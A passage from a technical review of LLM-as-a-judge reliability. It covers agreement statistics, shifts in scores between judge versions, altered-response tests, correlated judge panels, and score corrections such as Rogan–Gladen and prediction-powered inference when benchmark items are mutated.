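independent ones. With the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite for eight responses per question, the eight are worth about 1.7. The same reasoning applies to variants of one template. It is better to label one response to each of many unrelated items.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the choices of 21 judges from nine providers with the labels in three existing benchmarks. Each item contains two responses, and the judge has to choose the better one. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons by experts, who could also declare a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

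| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, explains only a small part of it. With three equally common outcomes, chance agreement is about one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them, so most of the gap seems to come from the judges' poor handling of ties.

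The change in the judges' ranking is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the paper gives both), while Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks. Some of the movement is noise, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.47 to 0.28. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences and JudgeBench measures whether the judge finds the correct answer, so a judge can be good at one and poor at the other.

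This shows that a judge checked on one set of items can do much worse on another. It is only indirect evidence about mutation, because the benchmarks differ in task and difficulty as well as in how their developers made them.

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.99 (1 means that every run gave the same verdicts) on MT-Bench. But it strongly favored one position. It chose the response shown first at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. In each of those cases, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, unless the responses are equally good.

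Swapping changed most judges' verdicts more often on the harder JudgeBench items, and the average share of changed verdicts rose from 10% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The researchers turned off or limited reasoning in several models to make the conditions comparable, so those judges may do better in ordinary use.

Turning off random sampling, which makes a model give the same verdict every time, doesn't make a grader reliable either. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source, and scored them by the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Qwen3-32B averaged 79.4% on single runs, 79.2% with random sampling turned off, and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict of three random runs. The other two models followed the same pattern.

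### Graders that rank alike but score differently

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited essay graders and measured constant shifts in their scores, which a correlation misses. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

On the Portuguese essays, the judges' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Sonnet had the slightly higher correlation, so an evaluator who chose a judge by correlation would have chosen Sonnet. On the English essays, the spread between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained human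 raters.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites and may be inaccurate. Errors in them would change how harsh each judge appears but not the 219 points, which come from comparing the judges with each other.

New model versions also shifted the scores:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
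| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

An evaluator who scored curated items with Sonnet 4.5 and mutated ones with Sonnet 4.6 could mistake the 133-point difference between the two models for an effect of the mutation. Evaluators can't always keep using the old version. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model scored no English essays.

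A newer or larger judge is not necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax M2. The only reliable gain from one model to the next was from the 1.7 to the 4 billion parameter Qwen3 judge.

Sunkavalli recommends an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-scored responses that the evaluator grades again whenever the judge changes. Scoring 20 essays with both versions of the judge detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. An anchor set needs far fewer responses than the 430 in the earlier calculation because both versions score the same essays, which cancels out the differences between essays.

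An anchor set can also be used to estimate how far to adjust a judge's scores, but the adjustment does not correct every error. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After Sunkavalli raised Nova Lite's scores by their average shortfall, measured on 100 anchor essays, the judge wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. More than a quarter of the decisions were still wrong because the judge's scores and the human scores ranked the essays differently.

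The size of the shift can also depend on the quality of the essay. On two of the four English essay sets, all 11 judges graded more harshly relative to people as the essays got better. The third set had no such pattern, and the fourth had the reverse. An adjustment measured on responses to curated items may therefore not suit mutated items if responses to the mutated items are better or worse on average. This is an inference, because the audit did not include generated or mutated items.

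Paraphrasing the rubric can also change which judges are harsher than others. The judges' order of harshness stayed nearly the same on the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more on the English ones (0.56). An evaluator who rewrites the rubric along with the items should measure the shift again.

### Altering responses so that the verdict is known

Instead of collecting labels, a researcher can change a response in a way that determines the correct verdict, as with the equivalent rewrites used to test answer matchers. A language model usually has to make the change when the response is free text, so someone has to check that the change is the intended one.

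*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. It tested five LLM judges on 2,400 altered answers, checked by people, with faults such as wrong units or a missing fact. The judges missed more than half of the drops in quality. Sometimes a judge described the fault in its explanation but did not lower the score. Those judges are now obsolete, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

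Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built the Judge Reliability Harness to automate such tests. GPT-4o mini alters the responses, Gemini 3 Pro checks whether each alteration has the intended effect, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it. They used it to test four judges on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on PERSUADE, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often a judge's verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

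| Alteration | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter, same content | 73% | Not reported | 48% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50% | 63% | Not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing disturbed them more. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score for only 38% of the identical copies, so their low agreement on the layout tests does not show that layout was the problem. A judge that disagrees with an essay's stored score will usually still disagree when the essay has extra blank lines. An evaluator can isolate the effect of a change by comparing the judge's score for the altered response with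 the same judge's score for the original.

PERSUADE also allows a rare comparison between human-written and generated text with the same judges. The tool generated new essays meant to deserve a particular score, and the judges matched that score 68% of the time, compared with 38% for the copies of the students' essays. A model had already checked each generated essay against its target score, and the tool tried again if the essay failed, which favours essays whose quality is obvious to a model. Testing a judge only on such essays would probably overestimate its accuracy on real ones.

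For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the tool edited 16 transcripts so that the agent violated the rubric and 16 so that the agent met it. The next table shows the results by judge. The first three columns are averages over all the tests on a benchmark.

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | Violations recognised | Compliance recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
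| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 for agents) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Dev and colleagues infer that Claude Opus 4.5 misses more violations than the others and that Gemini 2.5 Pro raises more false alarms. The samples are too small to support either conclusion. The 95% interval is 64% to 97% for 14 of 16 and 44% to 86% for 11 of 16. All the judges saw the same transcripts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But even if GPT-4o caught everything Opus did plus three more violations, a difference at least that large would arise by chance one time in four. The other tests had similarly small samples, with at least 10 each.

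The labels are another weak point. People edited 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain violations, partly because the model making the changes tended to avoid writing harmful content. They edited only 2 of the 16 compliant transcripts. For the other three benchmarks, a model checked the altered responses and people did not edit them. If some of the FORTRESS rewrites did not reverse the correct verdict, the judges' 50% on that test is partly due to the tool's errors.

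Altered responses can reveal specific weaknesses in a grader with little effort, and an evaluator can create them as easily for mutated items as for curated ones. They do not measure the grader's error rate in ordinary use, because models may rarely make the inserted mistakes and may often make others.

### Checking a grader by the order of the models

If evaluators already know that one model is much better than another, a sound benchmark should normally rank the better model higher. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check automatically built coding benchmarks at Meta. A program turns past code changes into tasks. An agent receives a change's title and summary and writes its own version, which GPT-5.5 scores from 0 to 100 by comparing it with what the engineers wrote. A score above a threshold counts as a pass, and the accepted benchmarks used thresholds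 between 60 and 80.

The program accepts a benchmark if it meets two conditions, called anchors. Each clearly stronger model's pass rate must be at least 5 percentage points higher than each weaker model's, and every model must pass between 10% and 85% of tasks. If the benchmark fails, the program usually changes the task selection first and the threshold last, but it isn't allowed to change the grader to get the expected order.

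To test whether the anchors would reveal a bad grader, the researchers deliberately broke the grader and scored the same agents' work on 52 tasks. They compared five pairs of models of different strength.

| Grader | Pass rates | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 64–73% | 5 of 5 |
| Compares with the wrong reference | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 90–96% | 5 of 5 |
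| Sees no reference | 90–100% | 5 of 5 |
| Scores by length | 54–65% | 3 of 5 |
| Passes any score of at least 10 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 |

All the broken graders failed, but the real grader also failed the normal rule, because two of the five gaps were smaller than 5 points. Only a relaxed version of the rule separated it from the broken graders. The grader in the third row never looked at the code but still ranked the models correctly, perhaps because the models that programmed better also wrote more convincing accounts. It failed only because it gave almost everything a passing grade, and it would have passed with a threshold of 94.

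The anchors also miss errors that affect all models alike. Three engineers reviewed 58 of the real grader's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader rejected an agent's work for leaving out a detail the task never mentioned. Such errors lower every pass rate without changing the models' ranking. The review may have missed some of these errors, because each task had only one reviewer, who could see the grader's reasoning.

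Shahidi and colleagues had no curated benchmark for comparison, and their main assumption can be wrong for mutated items. An evaluator may mutate a benchmark to find out whether a leading model had memorised the old answers. If it had, the order of the models should change, and a rule requiring the old order would reject a sound benchmark. It is safer to check only pairs of models that nobody expects to change places, such as a very large model and a very small one, but this detects fewer problems.

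### Treating the judge's prompt as an exam question

Land and Bikel used item response theory to find questions with wrong keys. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. The response under judgment takes the place of the student, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The wordings differ only in typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. The chance that the judge gives response j a score of at least k under wording p is

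P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the estimated quality of the response, which is the same for every wording of the prompt. The parameter α is how sharply the judge separates good responses from bad ones under a given wording, and β is the quality at which a score of at least k becomes more likely than not. If harmless changes to the prompt alter how quality relates to score, the judge is an unstable instrument.

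Choi and colleagues compute two measures from the fitted model. The first is how much the spread of quality among responses with the same score varies from one wording to another, and they accept a variation below 10%. The second is

reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates).

A reliability of 0.7, the lowest accepted value, means that 70% of the variation reflects differences between responses and 30% is measurement error. Neither measure needs human labels. Only judges that pass both are then compared with human ratings.

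The method can separate a judge that is sensitive to wording from one whose scores are mostly noise. But θ is whatever the judge measures consistently, which may not be quality. A judge that scored every response by its length would pass both tests. An evaluator could run the method separately on curated and mutated items and treat lower reliability on the mutated items as a warning. Even if reliability were the same on both, the judge might still accept more wrong answers on the mutated items.

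*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check that needs no labels. It measures how much of a judge's overall verdict is explained by the judge's own scores on the rubric's criteria. If the scores explain little of the verdict, something outside the rubric is driving it. A judge can also pass this check while applying every criterion wrongly.

### What a panel of judges is worth

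When several judges grade the same response, any disagreement over a yes-or-no verdict means that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

The formula for several responses to one question also gives the number of independent votes in a panel. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth

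n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because with this correlation the number can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found something similar for 21 combinations of judge and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. A second judge adds more if it comes from another family, since two judges are worth 1.5 independent votes at a correlation of 0.34 and 1.3 at 0.53.

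Measuring the correlation between judges' errors requires labels to identify those errors. Without labels, an evaluator can measure only how often judges agree, and two judges that always make the same mistakes agree as often as two that are always right. The correlation may also change on mutated items. If several judges recognise the original problem and overlook the changed condition, the panel could agree more often and be wrong more often.

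Panels of judges are useful for deciding which responses people should read first. But the responses judges disagree on are unusually hard, so an error rate measured only on them will overstate the error rate across all responses, as in the human check of safety judges.

### Comparing curated and mutated items directly

None of these checks replaces a labelled comparison of the two kinds of item. An evaluator can run one as follows.

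1. Fix the grader's version, prompt, threshold and extraction settings, and collect responses from the same models to both kinds of item.
2. Draw items at random from each set, with one response per item and no more than one variant per template.
3. Mix the two samples and hide each item's origin, the model's name and the grader's verdict.
4. Have two people label every response independently, working out the answer to a factual question before they see the stored key. A third person settles disagreements.
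5. For each set, count the truly positive and truly negative responses, and report how many of each the grader got right.

Hiding an item's origin matters because labellers who expect mutated items to be faulty may look harder for faults in them. This will not always work, since odd numbers or a strange scenario can reveal the origin. An evaluation should also report how often the two labellers disagree on each set. If they disagree much more often on mutated items, some of the grader's apparent errors on those items may be labelling errors.

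Random sampling wastes labels when positive responses are rare. Suppose a grader flags 1,400 of 10,000 responses. The evaluator can label 200 of the flagged responses and 400 of the others, then scale up the results for each group. If 64 of the 200 are truly positive, there are about 448 positives among all the flagged responses. If 2 of the 400 are positive, the grader missed about 43. Its estimated sensitivity is 448 out of 491, or 91%. This estimate is fragile, because finding 4 missed positives instead of 2 would lower it to 84%. The evaluator therefore needs to label many unflagged responses, even though most will be negative.

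The last table uses invented results for a mathematics test, with 600 labelled responses for each kind of item.

| | Curated items | Mutated items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 409 of 430 (95%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 162 of 170 (95%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Raw agreement | 95.2% | 92.5% |

Sensitivity fell by 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. Specificity hardly changed, although the sample can't rule out a shift of about 4 points in either direction. Raw agreement fell by less than 3 points and would not have shown that the grader rejected a larger share of correct answers but about the same share of incorrect ones. The evaluator can read the 30 correct answers that the grader rejected on mutated items to find out whether the key, the extraction or the comparison was at fault.

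## Correcting scores when the items have changed

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can estimate the true score from the reported one. This works only if those error rates hold for the items being graded. If the evaluator measured them on curated items and the grader makes different mistakes on mutated ones, the correction can leave a false gap between the scores on the two sets, or even widen it.

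### Two corrections

Rearranging the earlier formula for a grader's reported accuracy gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate,

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the first example of 200 responses, sensitivity and specificity were both 90% and the observed rate was 58%. The correction gives (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 60%, which is the true rate.

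Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the error rates. People label a random sample of responses, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its score on the rest:

corrected rate = observed rate − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample).

If people pass 60% of the sample and the grader passes 58%, the grader's average error is −2 points, and subtracting it raises the grader's pass rate from 58% to 60%.

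PPI also handles graded scores, because it needs only averages. Lee and colleagues show how to extend the Rogan–Gladen correction to graded scores, but the extension needs a rate for every combination of true score and grader's score. On a scale of 1 to 10, the evaluator would have to estimate 90 separate rates.

With either method, people should label whether an answer is true, not whether it matches the key, so that the correction covers wrong answer keys as well as the grader's mistakes.

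### A gap that the grader creates

Suppose a model answers 60% of curated items and 60% of mutated items correctly. The grader's specificity is 90% on both sets, but its sensitivity is 95% on curated items and only 80% on mutated ones. The observed rates are

- 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 61% on curated items
- 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 52% on mutated items.

The model appears to lose 9 points, although it does equally well on both sets.

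An evaluator who has labels only for curated items might use them to correct both scores. Both methods give a curated score of 60%. For the mutated score, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.52 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 49%. PPI subtracts the grader's average error on curated items, +1 point, and gives 51%. The false gap between the curated and mutated scores grows from 9 points to 11 with Rogan–Gladen and stays at 9 with PPI. If the evaluator uses labels on mutated items instead, J is 0.70, the average error is −8 points, and both methods give a mutated score of 60%.

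The result is different if the grader's error rates stay the same and only the model's accuracy changes. If the true rate on mutated items is 30%, the observed rate is 35.5%. If both methods still use the curated labels, Rogan–Gladen returns 30%, but PPI returns 34.5% because the grader's average error has risen from +1 point to +5.5 points. The average error rises because there are more wrong answers for the grader to accept by mistake and fewer right ones to reject.

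| What changes on the mutated items | True rate | Observed rate | Rogan–Gladen, curated labels | PPI, curated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 60% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| True rate falls to 30% | 30% | 35.5% | 30% | 34.5% |
| Sensitivity falls to 80%, true rate to 45% | 45% | 41.5% | 37% | 40.5% |

A method can also produce a correct estimate by chance. If sensitivity falls to 80% and the true rate falls to 30%, PPI with curated labels returns exactly 30% because the additional false positives and false negatives happen to cancel.

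### What each correction assumes

According to Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample and in the responses to be scored. PPI assumes the same of the grader's average error. Multiplying by precision assumes that precision is constant, so it also fails when the true rate changes.

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true rate of the scored responses at 50% and varied the true rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased. The simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, so this result applies only to changes in the true rate, though Lee and colleagues describe the estimator as unbiased under distribution shift.

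Lee and colleagues expect error rates to stay constant because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for the labelled and scored sets. That is weak support when the items have changed. The matchers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected far more correct answers in science than in mathematics, and the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested without an answer key rejected more of them as problems got harder. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of responses, or the type of prompt, could alter the error rates. Their test on real data could not detect this because they randomly split comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses, into the two sets.

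A mutation that makes questions harder without affecting the grader breaks only PPI's assumption. A mutation that changes the grader's error rates breaks both, apart from coincidences. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives how far off the Rogan–Gladen correction will then be:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J,

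where J comes from the labelled responses. In the false-gap example this is 0.60 × (−0.15) / 0.85, or −10.6 points, which takes 60% down to 49%. If sensitivity and specificity fall together, the two terms partly cancel.

### A correction that made a comparison worse

Fiedler studied this problem on real questions by having Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler also tested PPI++, a refinement of PPI that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

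| Method | Labels | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | | +4.8 | |
| No correction | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen's responses only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Both models' responses | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | Both models' responses | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The uncorrected scores ranked the models in the wrong order, and applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma more than doubled the error. PPI++ ranked them correctly but overstated the difference. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and test sets only once, so an unlucky split may explain part of the overestimate.

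In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting with Qwen's labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. So even if a grader's error rates on curated and mutated items don't differ significantly, an evaluator can't assume that the curated labels are enough to correct scores on both.

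This is direct evidence about reusing labels from one set of responses on another, but indirect evidence about mutation, because the sets come from different models answering questions from the same source.

### Confidence intervals

An uncorrected score can have a narrow interval that excludes the true rate. In the false-gap example, 10,000 responses to the mutated items give a 95% interval of 51% to 53%, but the true rate is 60%. Grading more responses narrows the interval without correcting the error.

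The interval for a corrected score has to include the uncertainty in the labels. For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues start from

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / J,

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of graded responses. The labelled sample contains m₁ truly correct and m₀ truly wrong responses. After a small adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled responses, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

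Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of PPI as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [share of wrong verdicts − (average error)²] / m,

where m is the number of labels. They prove that in large random samples this is always smaller than the variance of Rogan–Gladen, unless the grader is perfect. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, and it ignores how many of the labelled responses were correct, which is itself evidence about the true rate.

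PPI++ starts from that evidence and adds a weighted adjustment:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + w × (observed rate − grader's rate on the sample).

This is ordinary PPI when w = 1, and it uses only the human labels when w = 0. The evaluator chooses the w that gives the smallest variance. The next table applies these formulas to the mutated items in the false-gap example, with 2,000 graded responses and 300 others that people have labelled.

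| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.7 points |
| PPI | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than discarding the grader's verdicts and using the 300 labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when it does better than labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts and a large number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

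The judges did no better in Chen and colleagues' test on real data. For each of three other models, the test used 414 to 494 human comparisons with Claude Opus 4, 10% of them as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges added no visible precision. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

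PPI++ is more precise when there is a random sample of labelled responses to the mutated items. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when only curated labels exist and there is good reason to think the grader's error rates have not changed.

### When J is close to zero

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. When J is 0.1, a chance error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes 20 points in the corrected rate, which can then fall below 0% or above 100%. If J is 0, all models get the same observed rate, and no correction can recover their true rates. PPI++ works better in these cases because w shrinks towards zero, leaving an estimate based on the human labels.

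Mutation can lower J without an obvious change in the scores. In the earlier example of a judge without an answer key, J fell from 0.28 on the original items to 0 on the harder mutated ones. The judge's reported rate on the mutated items was 70%, and the true rate was 60%. Correcting the 70% with the specificity (30%) and J (0.28) from the original items gives (0.70 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.28, or 0%.

### Reusing curated labels

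Curated labels may still be useful if the grader's errors depend on something the evaluator can observe. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and then combining the corrected scores.

For an answer matcher, the groups could be forms of answer, such as whole numbers and fractions. Suppose a matcher accepts 98% of correct whole numbers and 70% of correct fractions, whether the item is curated or mutated. If whole numbers make up 90% of the correct answers to curated items but only 35% of those to mutated items, overall sensitivity falls from 95% on curated items to 80% on mutated ones, as in the false-gap example. Correcting each form separately would remove the gap. However, 300 labelled curated responses would include only about 18 correct fractions, so the estimated sensitivity for fractions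 could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The method also fails if the mutation produces a form of answer that no curated item has.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) adapts PPI to cases where the labelled and unlabelled data contain different mixes of features. The analyst can estimate the rate of correct responses for the labelled population, the unlabelled population or the two combined. An evaluator who has labelled curated items and wants a score for mutated ones needs the rate for the unlabelled population. The method assumes that responses with the same features are equally likely to be correct in both populations. A mutation that makes a question harder without changing how the responses look would break this assumption, because responses with the same visible features would be correct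 less often.

Methods that test for a difference instead of estimating a rate have similar requirements. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a judge's labels to compare two models and requires the judge to be equally accurate on both models' answers.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, checks for changes in the judge by having it rescore an anchor set, like the one Sunkavalli recommends, while it scores new responses. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change and attributed it to the judge in all 60 runs. If scores on the anchor set are stable, a new judge version is unlikely to have caused a drop in scores on mutated items, but the judge could still have always been worse at grading such items.

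### Dividing a labelling budget

To compare curated and mutated items, the evaluator subtracts one corrected score from the other, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances. With PPI, the evaluator can estimate this difference most precisely by dividing the labels between the two sets in proportion to the standard deviation of the grader's errors on each. In the false-gap example, the standard deviations are 0.26 for curated items and 0.39 for mutated ones, so 600 labels would divide into about 240 and 360, although an even split would be almost as precise.

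With 300 labels and 2,000 other graded responses for each set, the estimated difference would average zero, with a margin of about 6 points. Using all 600 labels on curated items would make the curated score more precise but leave the false 9-point gap in place.

Within each set, Lee and colleagues choose how many correct and how many wrong responses to label. If the grader marks 90% of responses correct, with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, their rule for the Rogan–Gladen correction would allocate about 55 of 300 labels to wrong responses. A random sample of 300 would contain about 20. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which responses are wrong, so finding 55 may require extra labelling. Oversampling wrong responses would also bias ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI), which needs a random sample.

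If the mutated items are variants of the curated ones, results on an original and its variants are related, so the evaluator can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling the original items, each with all its variants. Fiedler does the equivalent for two models by keeping their answers to the same question together.

### Passing a safety limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the observed-rate formula to the limit instead of the score. Here a positive verdict means the judge reports a failure.

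Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. A model exactly at the limit has an observed failure rate of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 13.5%. With 10,000 judged responses and 100 labelled ones, 10 of them failures, the formula from Feng and colleagues lowers the pass mark to an observed rate of 9.7%. The lower mark allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates and is meant to keep the chance of passing a model at the limit to 5%. A model then needs a true failure rate of about 5.5% to have an even chance of passing. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of 9.3% would give the model the same chance.

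The 5% guarantee depends on the labels coming from the same population as the judged responses. If the labels come from curated items and the judge catches only 60% of failures on mutated ones, a model at the limit has an observed failure rate of 10.5% and would pass more than a third of the time.

### Reading a published drop

Before a reader can interpret a lower score on mutated items as lower ability, the publication should provide

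1. the grader's version, prompt and settings, which should be the same for both sets
2. the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J on each set, with intervals
3. a corrected score for each set, based on labels from that set, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero
4. evidence that the mutated items are not simply harder, such as people's results on both versions.

If a publication has no labels, a reader can still calculate how much worse the grader would have to be on the mutated items to account for the whole drop in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues reported that average accuracy fell from 84.5% on AIME problems to 70.3% on their variants. If the grader made no mistakes on the originals and accepted no wrong answers to the variants, it would have had to reject 17% of the correct answers to the variants, which would be a high rate for whole-number answers. A drop from 84.5%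 to 82.5% would require the grader to reject only 2.4% of correct answers, and all three matchers tested by Huang and colleagues rejected at least 5% of correct answers even on ordinary mathematics questions.
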